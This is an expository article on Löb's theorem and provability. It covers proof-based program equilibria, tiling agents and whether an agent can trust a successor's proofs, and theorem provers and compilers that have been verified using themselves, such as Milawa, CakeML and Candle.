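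The result holds at every budget because the argument doesn't use Löb's theorem. The result also means that each program searches for a proof of a true sentence and fails to find one. S proves both sentences, since a proof can trace the two searches, but every proof of either sentence is longer than k symbols.

The theorem is about S, so it doesn't automatically apply to a system that fixes C and D as particular numbers. For searches without a length limit, the chain of worlds gives the same outcome in ordinary PA, with FairBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating from world 1 upward.

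### A refuted example and three more open problems

DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* includes DIMCID's match against CooperateBot as an exercise marked "easy" and gives the answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong, because DIMCID defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough.

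Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID tries to prove ¬p → q, which follows from p alone. A proof of p slightly shorter than the budget would give DIMCID a proof of this conditional, and DIMCID would defect. So a short enough proof of p makes p true, and by the bounded form of Löb's theorem p has a proof. This argument does not depend on the opponent's behaviour. DIMCID makes the same mistake as the agent that took $5 instead of $10, by acting on a conditional that holds only because its "if" part is false.

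This also settles one of the problems that the 2022 paper left open, the match between FairBot and DIMCID. Four of the paper's problems now stand as follows, with all results for S:

| Open problem | Status |
|---|---|
| 3. FairBot against CupodBot | Settled: FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, at every budget |
| 5. CupodBot against CIMCIC | Reduced to whether two proofs fit within the budget |
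| 6. FairBot against DIMCID | Settled: both defect when the budget is large enough |
| 9. A bounded version of PrudentBot | Constructed, but some of its matches depend on whether proofs fit within the budget |

### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run its opponent and copy the result. Two programs that did only this would run each other forever. Oesterheld fixed this problem in 2019 with εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1, after about 1/ε steps on average, and both cooperate.

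The program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With the payoffs above, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε) on average. This increases with q when ε is below one half, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. If ε is 0.01, always defecting gets the opponent 1.02 on average and always cooperating gets it 2.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, argue that simulation is easier to implement than proof search. Simulation also works on programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. It treats any two programs that behave identically the same way, which FairBot doesn't always do. CooperateBot and CupodTrollBot both cooperate with FairBot, but FairBot may be unable to prove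 this for CupodTrollBot within its budget.

Simulation is harder with three or more players. A program that simulates two opponents starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, and each of those does the same, so the process may never end. The program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but if that opponent defects, the program can't tell whether the defection was unprovoked or was punishment for the third player.

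Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so the simulations must end. With this shared randomness, suitable programs can achieve in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the payoff the others could limit that player to. Without it, simulation can't achieve every outcome that comparing source code can.

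Defenders of the proof-based approach reply that checking every text in order is only the simplest way to search. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* points out that two FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the known proof of their cooperation first. The paper conjectures that FairBots with a practical search method could run on an ordinary computer, but leaves this as an open problem. It also counts FairBot's refusal to cooperate with code it can't analyse as an advantage, since this rewards programmers for making their programs' cooperation easy to verify.

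Filan pointed out that making ε smaller reduces the risk of exploitation but lengthens the chain of simulations, while proving cooperation takes a fixed amount of computation. Oesterheld largely agreed, and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the simulations. That would reintroduce some proof, though only of a few specific kinds.

Programs that use the two methods can also cooperate with each other. CIMCIC can easily prove that if it cooperates, εGroundedFairBot will too, because εGroundedFairBot either cooperates at once or copies CIMCIC. Both programs therefore cooperate. PrudentBot can't strictly require that its opponent defect against DefectBot, because εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) therefore defines a version of PrudentBot that requires only a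 proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability.

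## Whether a program can trust its own proof system or its successor's

Program A acts on a proof of one sentence about its own output, but a program that hands its work to another program has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, of sentences it can't list in advance. To justify this within its own proof system, S, it would have to prove the reflection principle □φ → φ for every sentence φ, which amounts to proving that whatever S proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent S proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. A program that has already proved φ doesn't need the reflection principle for φ.

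### When knowing that a proof exists is not enough

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine M that reasons in a formal system S and may take a certain action only after proving a sentence A. M builds an assistant that also reasons in S and signals when it has proved A. From the signal, M can conclude □A, the statement that A is provable in S, but it can't infer A from □A. M has to fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

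The programmer could let M act on □A as well as on A. Weaver shows that this helps in only some cases:

| Situation | What M has proved | Can M now act? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reports a proof of A | □A | Yes |
| A proof of A exists but is too long to write out | □A | Yes |
| A is "for all n, B(n)", and every single case has a proof | for all n, □B(n) | No |
| A is either true or provable | A ∨ □A | No |

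No consistent system that contains PA can always infer "every case is true" from "every case has a proof". Let S be such a system, and let B(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S proves that every B(n) has a proof in S, by considering two cases. If n codes no proof of 0 = 1, a finite check proves B(n). If n does code one, S proves everything, including B(n). If S could then infer that every B(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

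Deleting every "S proves" from M's theorems before acting on them doesn't work either. PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves that" from both halves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Tiling agents

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the same problem in programs that replace themselves. They call an agent *tiling* if it approves the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem causes a difficulty for the most direct way to describe such agents in formal logic, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

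In announcing the draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains why an agent that rewrites itself might want proofs and not just tests. Small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 rewrites would be about 63%. Proofs from true axioms carry no such separate risk at each step.

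Weaver notes that handing over actions to a successor is harder than using an assistant. M needs to trust the assistant only about A, but an agent that activates a successor has to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. It can't check these one by one, because an agent that had to consider each of its successor's possible actions and observations could build only successors much smaller than itself. Yudkowsky's Vingean principle requires an agent to reason about its successor's actions only in general terms.

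### The double-or-nothing game

Benja Fallenstein's post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* turns the problem into a game. You start with a score of one. In each round your opponent shows you the code of a program, and you can take your winnings, double your score or self-destruct, which loses everything. If you double, that program plays the next round in your place, and the opponent shows it another program. The opponent is trying to cause a self-destruction, so you should double only when shown a *safe* program, one that never self-destructs and doubles only when shown a safe program.

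Let PA(0) be PA, and let PA(n+1) be PA(n) with the added axioms "if PA(n) proves C, then C" for every sentence C. These axioms express the assumption that PA(n) is sound, which is stronger than the consistency axiom that turns PA into PA+1. The program AI(n) searches a huge but finite number of theorems of PA(n) and doubles if one of them is that the program it was shown is safe. Otherwise it takes the winnings.

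If AI(7) is shown AI(6), AI(7) doubles. PA(7) can prove that AI(6) doubles only on programs that PA(6) proves safe, and PA(7)'s added axioms imply that those programs are safe. If AI(7) is shown a copy of itself, the same argument would need "if PA(7) proves that p is safe, then p is safe", and PA(7) has no such axiom. Löb's theorem shows that PA(7) can't prove this for every p either, because it would then also prove that programs that self-destruct immediately are safe.

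Even if the opponent helps by presenting AI(6), AI(5) and so on, there can be only seven doublings. AI(0) is then in control, and it can accept only programs that PA proves safe without any reflection principle, such as one that always takes the winnings.

Starting with a stronger system doesn't remove the limit. A program that uses all the systems PA(0), PA(1), PA(2), … together can accept AI(n) as its successor for any n, but after that only n more successors can follow. Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than its predecessor, even if it has faster hardware and more memory.

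### Recognising copies, and leaving the level open

A program can use quining to recognise copies of itself. One commenter suggested a program that searches for a proof that the next program is equivalent to itself, and doubles if it finds one. This works even if the first program can't predict later programs' moves because they have far more computing time.

Yudkowsky objected that such a program treats replacing itself differently from every other action. An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors would be acting on the outside world, so the special rule for replacing itself wouldn't cover the copy.

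Fallenstein's own proposal keeps general reasoning but leaves the level of the ladder open. Add a constant K to the language of PA, without fixing its value, and add the axioms "if PA(K) proves C, then C" for sentences C that don't mention K. Call the result PA_K. The program AI_K doubles if it finds a proof in PA_K that the next program is safe for K steps, meaning that no chain of at most K accepted programs leads to self-destruction. PA_K can argue as follows, assuming that K is above 0:

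1. Suppose AI_K accepts p. By its code, PA_K proves that p is safe for K steps.
2. Writing a number n for K throughout that proof gives a proof in PA(n+1) that p is safe for n steps. PA can verify that this works for every n.
3. Taking n to be K − 1, PA(K) proves that p is safe for K − 1 steps.
4. By the added axioms, p is safe for K − 1 steps.
5. AI_K never self-destructs and accepts only programs that are safe for K − 1 steps. So AI_K is safe for K steps.

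The argument doesn't trace AI_K's search, so the argument's length doesn't depend on how many theorems AI_K examines. AI_K finds the argument and accepts a copy of itself. The argument lowers K by one at each step, but every program in the chain can have the same code because K never has a definite value.

Fallenstein later reported a problem with the proof and posted a second attempt. Line 4 does have a gap. Each axiom covers a single sentence, but the sentence in line 3 contains a numeral for K − 1, whose value isn't fixed. The step needs the stronger axioms "for all x, if PA(K) proves C(x), then C(x)". If the whole ladder uses axioms of this form, the argument is valid.

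However, PA_K is a weak theory. Replacing K with 0 turns any PA_K proof into a PA(1) proof, so PA_K proves no sentence without K that PA(1) doesn't also prove. Fallenstein suggests adding the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on, so that the system can prove everything that any PA(n) proves. Any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so they create no contradiction, but K is then larger than every ordinary natural number.

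### Changing what a program must prove before it acts

Weaver leaves provability unchanged and adds a predicate, "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. One axiom is "if A, then A is assertible". Weaver omits the converse, "if A is assertible, then A", because adopting it would mean accepting all justifications as sound, including those that rely on the converse itself.

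Omitting the converse, that every assertible sentence holds, prevents the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. With the converse, "L is assertible" would imply L, so L would not be assertible, which is L itself, and L would also be true. Without the converse, the argument shows only that L is false. The logic must also drop the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility.

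Weaver's system contains PA, the rules for assertibility and an axiom that its other axioms are assertible. It proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. Weaver then adds the *box rule* for actions. Under this rule, whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. M can now act in all four situations in the table. If every B(n) has a proof, then every B(n) is assertible, and the axioms make "for all n, B(n)" assertible too.

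The box rule is safe if the original theory of arithmetic is sound, since the new system then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. If the original theory is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the new system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule allows any action that 0 = 1 would allow. The programmer assumes that the theory is sound when choosing the rule for action, and M never proves it.

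To let a successor act, Weaver needs something close to Fallenstein's open constant. Each agent in an infinite sequence acts only if it proves that the goal is assertible to a certain depth. Depth here counts the repetitions in "it is assertible that it is assertible that …". The depth drops by one with each agent and does so forever, which is impossible for ordinary numbers but consistent in a theory that never fixes the depths' values. Weaver thinks the problem as posed probably has no standard solution, and offers a simpler alternative in which the second agent proves theorems but does not act.

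James Payor's post *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes the condition for accepting a successor in a different way. In a puzzle adapted from Slepnev, a program must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The goal is for every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate. A program can't approve itself if it accepts a successor only when the proof system S proves that the successor and all its later successors will take the chocolate. It would have to prove that S never proves this about a program that refuses chocolate, and hence that S is consistent.

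Payor instead calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts a successor Y, S proves that Y is good. "Good" appears in its own definition only inside "S proves", so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a property exists. Suppose a program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when S proves that Y is good. To show that this program is good, S has to prove "if S proves that Y is good, then S proves that Y is good". This is a tautology, so S proves that the program is good, and the program therefore accepts its own copy.

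It also accepts Payor's earlier program, which requires the original, stronger condition. It doesn't accept a program that relies on a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because S can't in general get from □□φ to □φ. A reader suspected that the definition had many solutions and that programs built on different solutions would distrust each other, but then pointed out that all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

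This method also depends on soundness. Suppose S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. S then proves that every sentence has a proof in S, so any program that provably takes the chocolate counts as good, whatever successors it accepts. Payor calls the method brittle because it works only where the programmer can add a layer of "S proves" just before another proof search. Payor credits the idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier.

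### Logics without Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem needs self-referring sentences, necessitation, distribution and inner necessitation. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) looks at logics in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". The usual logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Many also include or imply the counterpart of inner necessitation, that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. If a logic with both also allows self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem applies and the agent knows everything, including falsehoods.

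Ahrenbach therefore drops the axiom that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. In one of the two resulting logics, an agent never believes something while also believing that it doesn't know it. Löb's theorem no longer follows, and the agent can hold that everything it knows is true, whereas PA can't prove that everything it proves is true.

For knowledge, however, this repair isn't enough. Let L be "the agent does not know L".

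1. If the agent knows L, then L is true, so the agent doesn't know L. Hence the agent doesn't know L.
2. That is what L says, so the logic proves L.
3. By necessitation, the agent knows L, which contradicts line 1.

This argument, which Richard Montague published in a similar form in 1963, doesn't use the axiom that Ahrenbach drops. The new logics are consistent as long as they contain no such sentence, but Ahrenbach changed the old ones because human-like agents can reason about such sentences. The argument doesn't affect the belief operator, because beliefs may be false.

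A program that searches for proofs in PA couldn't drop inner necessitation anyway. PA can verify any correct proof, so inner necessitation is a theorem about provability in PA and holds however the program is written.

### Systems that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic. Dan Willard has studied systems just below that threshold. The system in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) treats multiplication as a relation between three numbers and can't prove that every two numbers have a product. It therefore can't prove the existence of the very large numbers that Gödel's argument uses to code proofs about proofs.

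Willard starts from a theory such as PA and builds a system that proves all of that theory's theorems of the form "for all n, this simple check succeeds", translated into the new system's language. The system also proves that it never proves both a sentence of this form and its negation. Such sentences matter to whether a program can trust its successor, since "this program never self-destructs" is one of them.

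The restrictions are severe, though. The result holds for a version of semantic tableaux, a method that proves a sentence by breaking its negation into parts until every part leads to a contradiction. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that adding the axiom that every two numbers have a product makes Gödel's limit apply to tableaux again. For ordinary proofs, which can use modus ponens freely, even the axiom that every number has a successor is enough to restore the limit. For many everyday calculations, a program using such a restricted system could not prove that the calculation finishes.

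Willard's systems contain an axiom, built with the diagonal lemma, that means roughly "no contradiction follows from these axioms, including this one". Each system proves its own consistency by citing this axiom, so the proof isn't evidence that the system is consistent. The difficult part is showing that adding the axiom doesn't create a contradiction, which Willard proves from outside the system.

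Sergei Artemov claims that PA proves its own consistency. He takes consistency to be the infinite list of statements "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", one for each ordinary number n. *Provability of Consistency* argues for these derivation by derivation, using what he calls a *selector proof*. This consists of a computable function s and a PA proof that, for every x, s(x) is a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". He argues that the usual sentence Con(PA), "for all x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", is too strong because in non-standard models x also ranges over infinite numbers that code no real proof.

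Selector proofs of this list are surprisingly easy to construct. The argument Weaver uses to show that every B(n) has a proof already supplies one. If x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, s(x) is the check that confirms this, and if it does, s(x) derives the required sentence from 0 = 1. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) shows that the same construction works for every theory with a modest amount of arithmetic and a mechanical test for its axioms, even if the theory is inconsistent.

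Artemov accepts this. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) says the trick proves the list but not consistency, because s(x) should show why x contains no contradiction. His own function does this with partial truth definitions. In Grobner's version for the set theory ZF, s(x) picks out the finitely many axioms used in x and proves them consistent.

Critics objected on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thought that results of this kind had long been known. Someone signing as Riki, in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, granted that "PA proves that it proves every case" is stronger than "PA proves every case", but called the resulting notion of consistency very weak. Artemov replied that this notion wasn't his real proposal. Riki answered that Artemov's real proof is an informal version of the same statement, and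 that formalising it directly gives a proof of that statement.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that PA has a selector proof of a theory's consistency exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, so is that theory". PA trivially proves this conditional when the theory is PA itself, but can't prove it for PA plus the axiom Con(PA) unless PA is inconsistent. Gadsby takes no position on what consistency means.

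Artemov writes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI, but it seems to help very little with the problem of trusting a successor. A program can already check whether the last line of a particular proof is 0 = 1. It lacks a general guarantee about proofs that its successor hasn't found yet, and a selector proof doesn't provide one.

Gadsby's test suggests a more modest use, in which a programmer lets a program accept successors whose theory can be proved consistent on the assumption that its own theory is. A program using PA could then accept one that uses PA, or PA with the slow consistency axiom, but not one that uses PA+1. Consistency is enough for safety claims like those in Fallenstein's game, because an unsafe program has a finite chain that ends in self-destruction, and PA can prove that such a chain exists. The programmer would still have to trust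 that PA is consistent.

### Trust as a matter of probability

An agent could also treat its future conclusions as good evidence without being certain they are true. *Logical induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises those probabilities over time. It works like a betting market in which no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

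In the discussion of *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor describes the self-trust this method gives an agent. In the long run, the agent expects its future probabilities to agree with its present ones. If it is told that its future self will give a sentence probability p, it moves its own probability towards p. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agent never asserts □φ → φ as a theorem. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, so the agent may first make a finite number of bad judgements, with no bound on when they stop, and one of them could be its choice of successor. The method is computable but far too slow to use.

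*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) takes a similar view of heuristic estimators, which estimate a quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. An estimator that trusts itself would raise its estimate on learning that a good argument for a higher value exists, even without seeing the argument. The paper treats this as plausible and identifies no obstacle like Löb's theorem, since the estimator can lower its estimate again in response to new arguments.

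Some recent work on tiling has moved in this direction. In the comments on Demski's November 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, someone who is probably Demski reports having lost interest in the Löbian approach, because probabilistic results look strong enough and their solutions "much less suspicious-looking". The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describe an agent that can predict its successor's best choice only approximately. An error of ε in that prediction adds at most ε to what the agent could hope to gain by modifying itself. The agent will leave itself unchanged in the long run only if learning shrinks the error to zero for all the modifications it might consider.

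Payor is less convinced that probabilities are needed. He thinks whatever works with probabilities should also work in logic once some missing pieces are added, and he asks why an agent should trust its probabilities about safety.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Yudkowsky didn't claim that real AI systems would work like tiling agents. Commenting on the 2013 announcement, he wrote that anyone able to build a safe AI would by then not be troubled by the Löb problem, and that it was neither obvious nor certain that studying the problem brought a safe AI closer. He argued that one should be able to solve the simple version first. Someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, for example, doesn't understand the game well enough to write a practical chess program. A precise model also shows what fails when probabilities replace proofs.

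One commenter replied that there are perhaps ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on any one of them is unlikely to matter. They said a self-improving AI might just as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own weights. They thought it better to wait until the design of advanced AI became clearer.

Wei Dai had raised a more technical doubt in the discussion of Fallenstein's game, suggesting that an AI that reasons about mathematics with probabilities might never face the Löbian obstacle, or might face a version so different that the work on proofs wouldn't apply. Fallenstein expected self-reference to cause trouble for such an AI too, in another form, and preferred to start with proofs because the problem there was at least clear.

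The results so far support Dai on the obstacle itself, since logical induction has a form of self-trust that no consistent proof system can have. But they don't yet give an agent assurance about a particular successor before it starts running, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from proofs.

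## Compilers and proof checkers that have been verified with themselves

Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for a 2009 dissertation. It starts with a simple proof checker, short enough for mathematicians to verify by reading, and later replaces it with more powerful ones. Before each new checker runs, the current one verifies it. Kookamara's *Milawa*, an introduction to the project, describes this as checker A verifying B, B verifying C, and so on.

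### How Milawa replaces its own checker

Milawa's logic is about recursive functions on whole numbers, symbols and lists, and a computer can run these functions as programs. The proof checker is one of them, so the logic can express and prove theorems about it. As Davis and Myreen explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015), the original checker, called Level 1, accepts only proofs that spell out every step using the primitive rules. To install a new checker, a user must first prove its *fidelity claim*, which is roughly:

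Whenever the new checker accepts x as a proof, there is a proof p with the same conclusion that the Level 1 checker accepts.

The current checker verifies the proof of this claim, and a command called `switch` then puts the new checker in its place.

This procedure avoids the Löbian obstacle because the fidelity claim isn't a reflection principle. If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, the claim lets Milawa infer that the Level 1 checker accepts some proof of φ, written □₁φ. It doesn't let Milawa infer φ from □₁φ. The program takes that last step outside the logic, by adding φ to its list of theorems. Weaver's machine M does the same when its programmer lets it act on □A as well as on A. The new checkers therefore prove nothing that Level 1 couldn't prove in principle, though they accept shorter proofs.

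The method also needs a sound logic, as Payor's did, because a consistent but unsound logic could approve a checker that accepts false formulas.

Level 2 adds 26 rules, each of which replaces several primitive steps. One of them derives "B or A" directly from "A or B", which at Level 1 requires "not A or A" as an intermediate step. Level 2's fidelity proof had to pass the Level 1 checker, and with its supporting theorems it takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Later levels add rules for equality, splitting into cases and rewriting, up to Level 11, which accepts whole proof strategies as single steps.

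Davis and Myreen measured the benefit on one moderately difficult theorem. They couldn't construct a Level 1 proof of it even with 25 gigabytes of memory. The Level 2 proof took almost nine hours to check, and the Level 11 proof took less than three minutes.

### From Milawa's logic to machine code

The chain of fidelity proofs can be trusted only if the Level 1 checker and the software that runs it are correct. Davis and Magnus Myreen verified both in HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step). HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), in which statements can be about all functions or all sets of numbers, as well as all numbers. HOL is strong enough to define truth for Milawa's weaker logic and to prove that Milawa's rules preserve it.

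Davis and Myreen also wrote Jitawa, a system for running Lisp programs such as Milawa, and verified its 8,200 lines of machine code. They then proved that, for any input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or produces output in which every formula labelled a theorem is true.

A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem. To rule this out, Davis and Myreen ran their program through all the replacements from Level 1 to Level 11, which took five days and produced no error. The verification uncovered two minor bugs that careful readers of the code had missed, though neither seems to allow a proof of a false statement.

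Someone who relies on the theorem still has to trust HOL4, the operating system and the mathematical model of the processor. They must also trust that the definitions, such as the one for truth in Milawa's logic, express what Davis and Myreen intended.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates a program into machine code. If the compiler has a bug, the machine code may misbehave even when someone has proved the original program correct. In *Self-compilation and self-verification*, Kumar (2016) describes a compiler for CakeML, a programming language based on Standard ML, and a way to extend a proof about the compiler to its own machine code.

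The compiler begins as a mathematical function in HOL4, called `compile` here. A tool translates that function into a CakeML program, c. The method then combines three theorems, all proved in HOL4:

1. For every CakeML program p, `compile`(p) behaves as p does.
2. The program c computes the function `compile`.
3. `compile`(c) = m, where m is a particular list of low-level instructions.

By line 1, m behaves as c does, and by line 2, c computes `compile`, so m is a correct low-level version of the compiler. Applying `compile` to its own source raises no extra problem. Line 1 is about how programs behave, not about provability, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

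HOL4 proves line 3 by calculating `compile`(c) within the logic, which takes a lot of computation. The later version described in *Verified CakeML compiler backend* passes each program through 12 intermediate languages and can produce code for five kinds of machine. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025) presents a method of calculation inside HOL4 that made evaluating this part of the compiler about ten times faster.

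Kumar packaged the compiler in an interactive program that reads CakeML code, compiles it and runs it. The final theorem is that if an x86-64 processor starts in a suitable state, this program's machine code behaves according to the definition of CakeML. About 30 lines of C, compiled with unverified tools, set up the starting state. The user has to trust those tools, the hardware, the operating system and HOL4. The processor model covers only some instructions and leaves out virtual memory.

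Kumar's method protects against an attack that Ken Thompson described in his Turing Award lecture, in which a compiler recognises its own source and inserts a malicious feature into every new copy of itself, leaving no trace in the source. The method doesn't use an existing compiler to produce m, so an attacker would have to corrupt HOL4 instead. Other proof checkers could in principle recheck HOL4's proofs, but the proofs from these long calculations were too large for this to be practical.

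### Candle

HOL Light is another proof assistant for higher-order logic, with a kernel of about 400 lines that applies the rules of the logic. Only the kernel's functions can create an object of type "theorem", so a bug elsewhere should not produce a false one. This protection depends on OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) mentions two loopholes. One OCaml feature can bypass the type system, and because programs can modify strings, someone can change what a theorem states after the kernel has proved it.

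Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) proves that only the kernel can create theorems by reasoning about how CakeML programs run, instead of relying on the type system as is usual. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* gives the resulting guarantee that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. HOL4 checked this guarantee down to the machine code. It covers only a special output channel that the kernel controls, because any user can write a program that prints "0 = 1 is a theorem" on the screen.

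Candle was verified in HOL4, a separate program, so it has not verified itself in the strict sense. Kumar's plan was to export the correctness proof from HOL4 and have the verified kernel check it. Success would be good but not conclusive evidence, because a faulty checker might wrongly accept the proof of its own correctness, like the lenient checker in Henkin's example, which accepted anything as a proof of one particular sentence.

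### Higher-order logic inside itself

HOL4 and Candle use essentially the same logic, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what either can prove about the other. Within this limit, *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, describes a universe of sets within HOL, defines what each HOL formula means in that universe, and proves that each rule of inference is sound, meaning that if its premises hold in every model (a structure in which all the axioms are true), so does its conclusion.

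This result does not imply that HOL is consistent. If HOL had no models, every formula would hold in all of them, and even rules that led to a contradiction would count as sound in this sense. Proving consistency also requires proving that a model exists, which HOL can't do for itself unless it is inconsistent.

HOL cannot construct the model because of its axiom of infinity, which states that an infinite collection exists. Without that axiom, the sets built from the empty set in finitely many steps are enough for a model, and Kumar and colleagues use HOL to prove the weaker logic consistent. For the full logic, they assume that a universe of sets containing an infinite set exists. John Harrison had earlier added an axiom to HOL for the same purpose. Kumar and colleagues instead attach the assumption to the theorems that need it, which leaves the logic unchanged.

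In both versions, HOL plus an extra assumption proves that HOL is consistent, but not that the extended system is. Similarly, PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, but not that PA+1 is.

### A reflection principle in HOL4

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) go further and obtain "if φ is provable, then φ". They assume that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory don't guarantee there is one. They use it to build a model of HOL within HOL. The argument for a sentence φ is then:

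1. Suppose φ has a proof in HOL.
2. HOL's rules are sound, so φ is true in the model.
3. φ has the same meaning inside the model as outside it, so φ holds.

Line 3 needs its own proof because φ is about sets inside the model but about HOL4's own functions and types outside it. Fallenstein and Kumar provide a program that takes a particular φ and produces a HOL4 proof that the two meanings agree. No single theorem could cover every φ, because HOL cannot define truth for all its own sentences (Tarski's theorem).

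The result is compatible with Löb's theorem because "provable" here means provable in HOL without the large cardinal. A program that assumes the large cardinal can therefore trust a successor that doesn't, but this argument doesn't let it trust an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented *model polymorphism*, a technique for programs that replace themselves. It assumes an infinite series of large cardinals and doesn't specify which model a proof refers to, much as Fallenstein's constant K left the level of the ladder unspecified.

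Fallenstein and Kumar wrote the program partly to find out what the theory had overlooked. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, reports that the main unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which allows one theorem to apply to objects of many types. The two planned to build toy agents in HOL next.

### Checkers for Rocq, Lean and Metamath

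Rocq, known as Coq until 2025, is a proof assistant based on type theory, so it checks a proof by checking that an expression has the right type. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes a type checker, written and verified in Coq, for a close relative of Coq's own type theory. The proof shows that the checker accepts every correctly typed expression and no others.

*Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) points out that the MetaCoq proof assumes *normalization*, roughly that every calculation on a well-typed expression ends. The checker compares expressions by simplifying them, so without normalization it might run forever. Normalization also implies that the type theory is consistent, so Coq, if it is consistent, cannot prove normalization for a theory as strong as its own.

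Lean checked the results of Duclaux and colleagues and of Saitou and Noguchi. Its logic is slightly stronger than standard Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, according to *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026). Mario Carneiro showed earlier that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. His result doesn't rule out bugs in Lean's kernel.

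*Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug, one that lets a checker accept a proof of something false, in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history. The Lean 4 developers extended the kernel to make it faster, adding features such as built-in arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for nested inductive types, which are data types defined using lists or other structures of themselves. These changes introduced some soundness bugs.

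Lean4Lean is a second checker for Lean 4, written in Lean so that Lean can prove theorems about it. Its verification was partly complete in 2024 and still under way in 2026, when nested inductive types were among the last parts without a formal treatment.

Metamath Zero, also by Carneiro, is a project related to Metamath, a proof language with very simple rules. Its goal is to verify its own checker down to the executable program, so that people could use the checker on more complicated systems.

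For Milawa, Candle, MetaCoq and Lean4Lean, the table separates what has been proved about the program from what consistency still requires:

| Checker | What has been proved | Proved in | Further assumption for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | It outputs only true theorems, down to machine code | HOL4 | None, since HOL is stronger than Milawa's logic |
| Candle | It exports only valid theorems, down to machine code | HOL4 | A universe of sets with an infinite set exists |
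| MetaCoq | It accepts exactly the correctly typed expressions | Coq | Normalization |
| Lean4Lean | Verification in progress | Lean | Set theory with inaccessible cardinals is consistent |

A proof that a checker follows its rules can use the same logic that the checker implements, though it can take years to complete. Proving that those rules never lead to a contradiction requires a stronger logic or an extra assumption.

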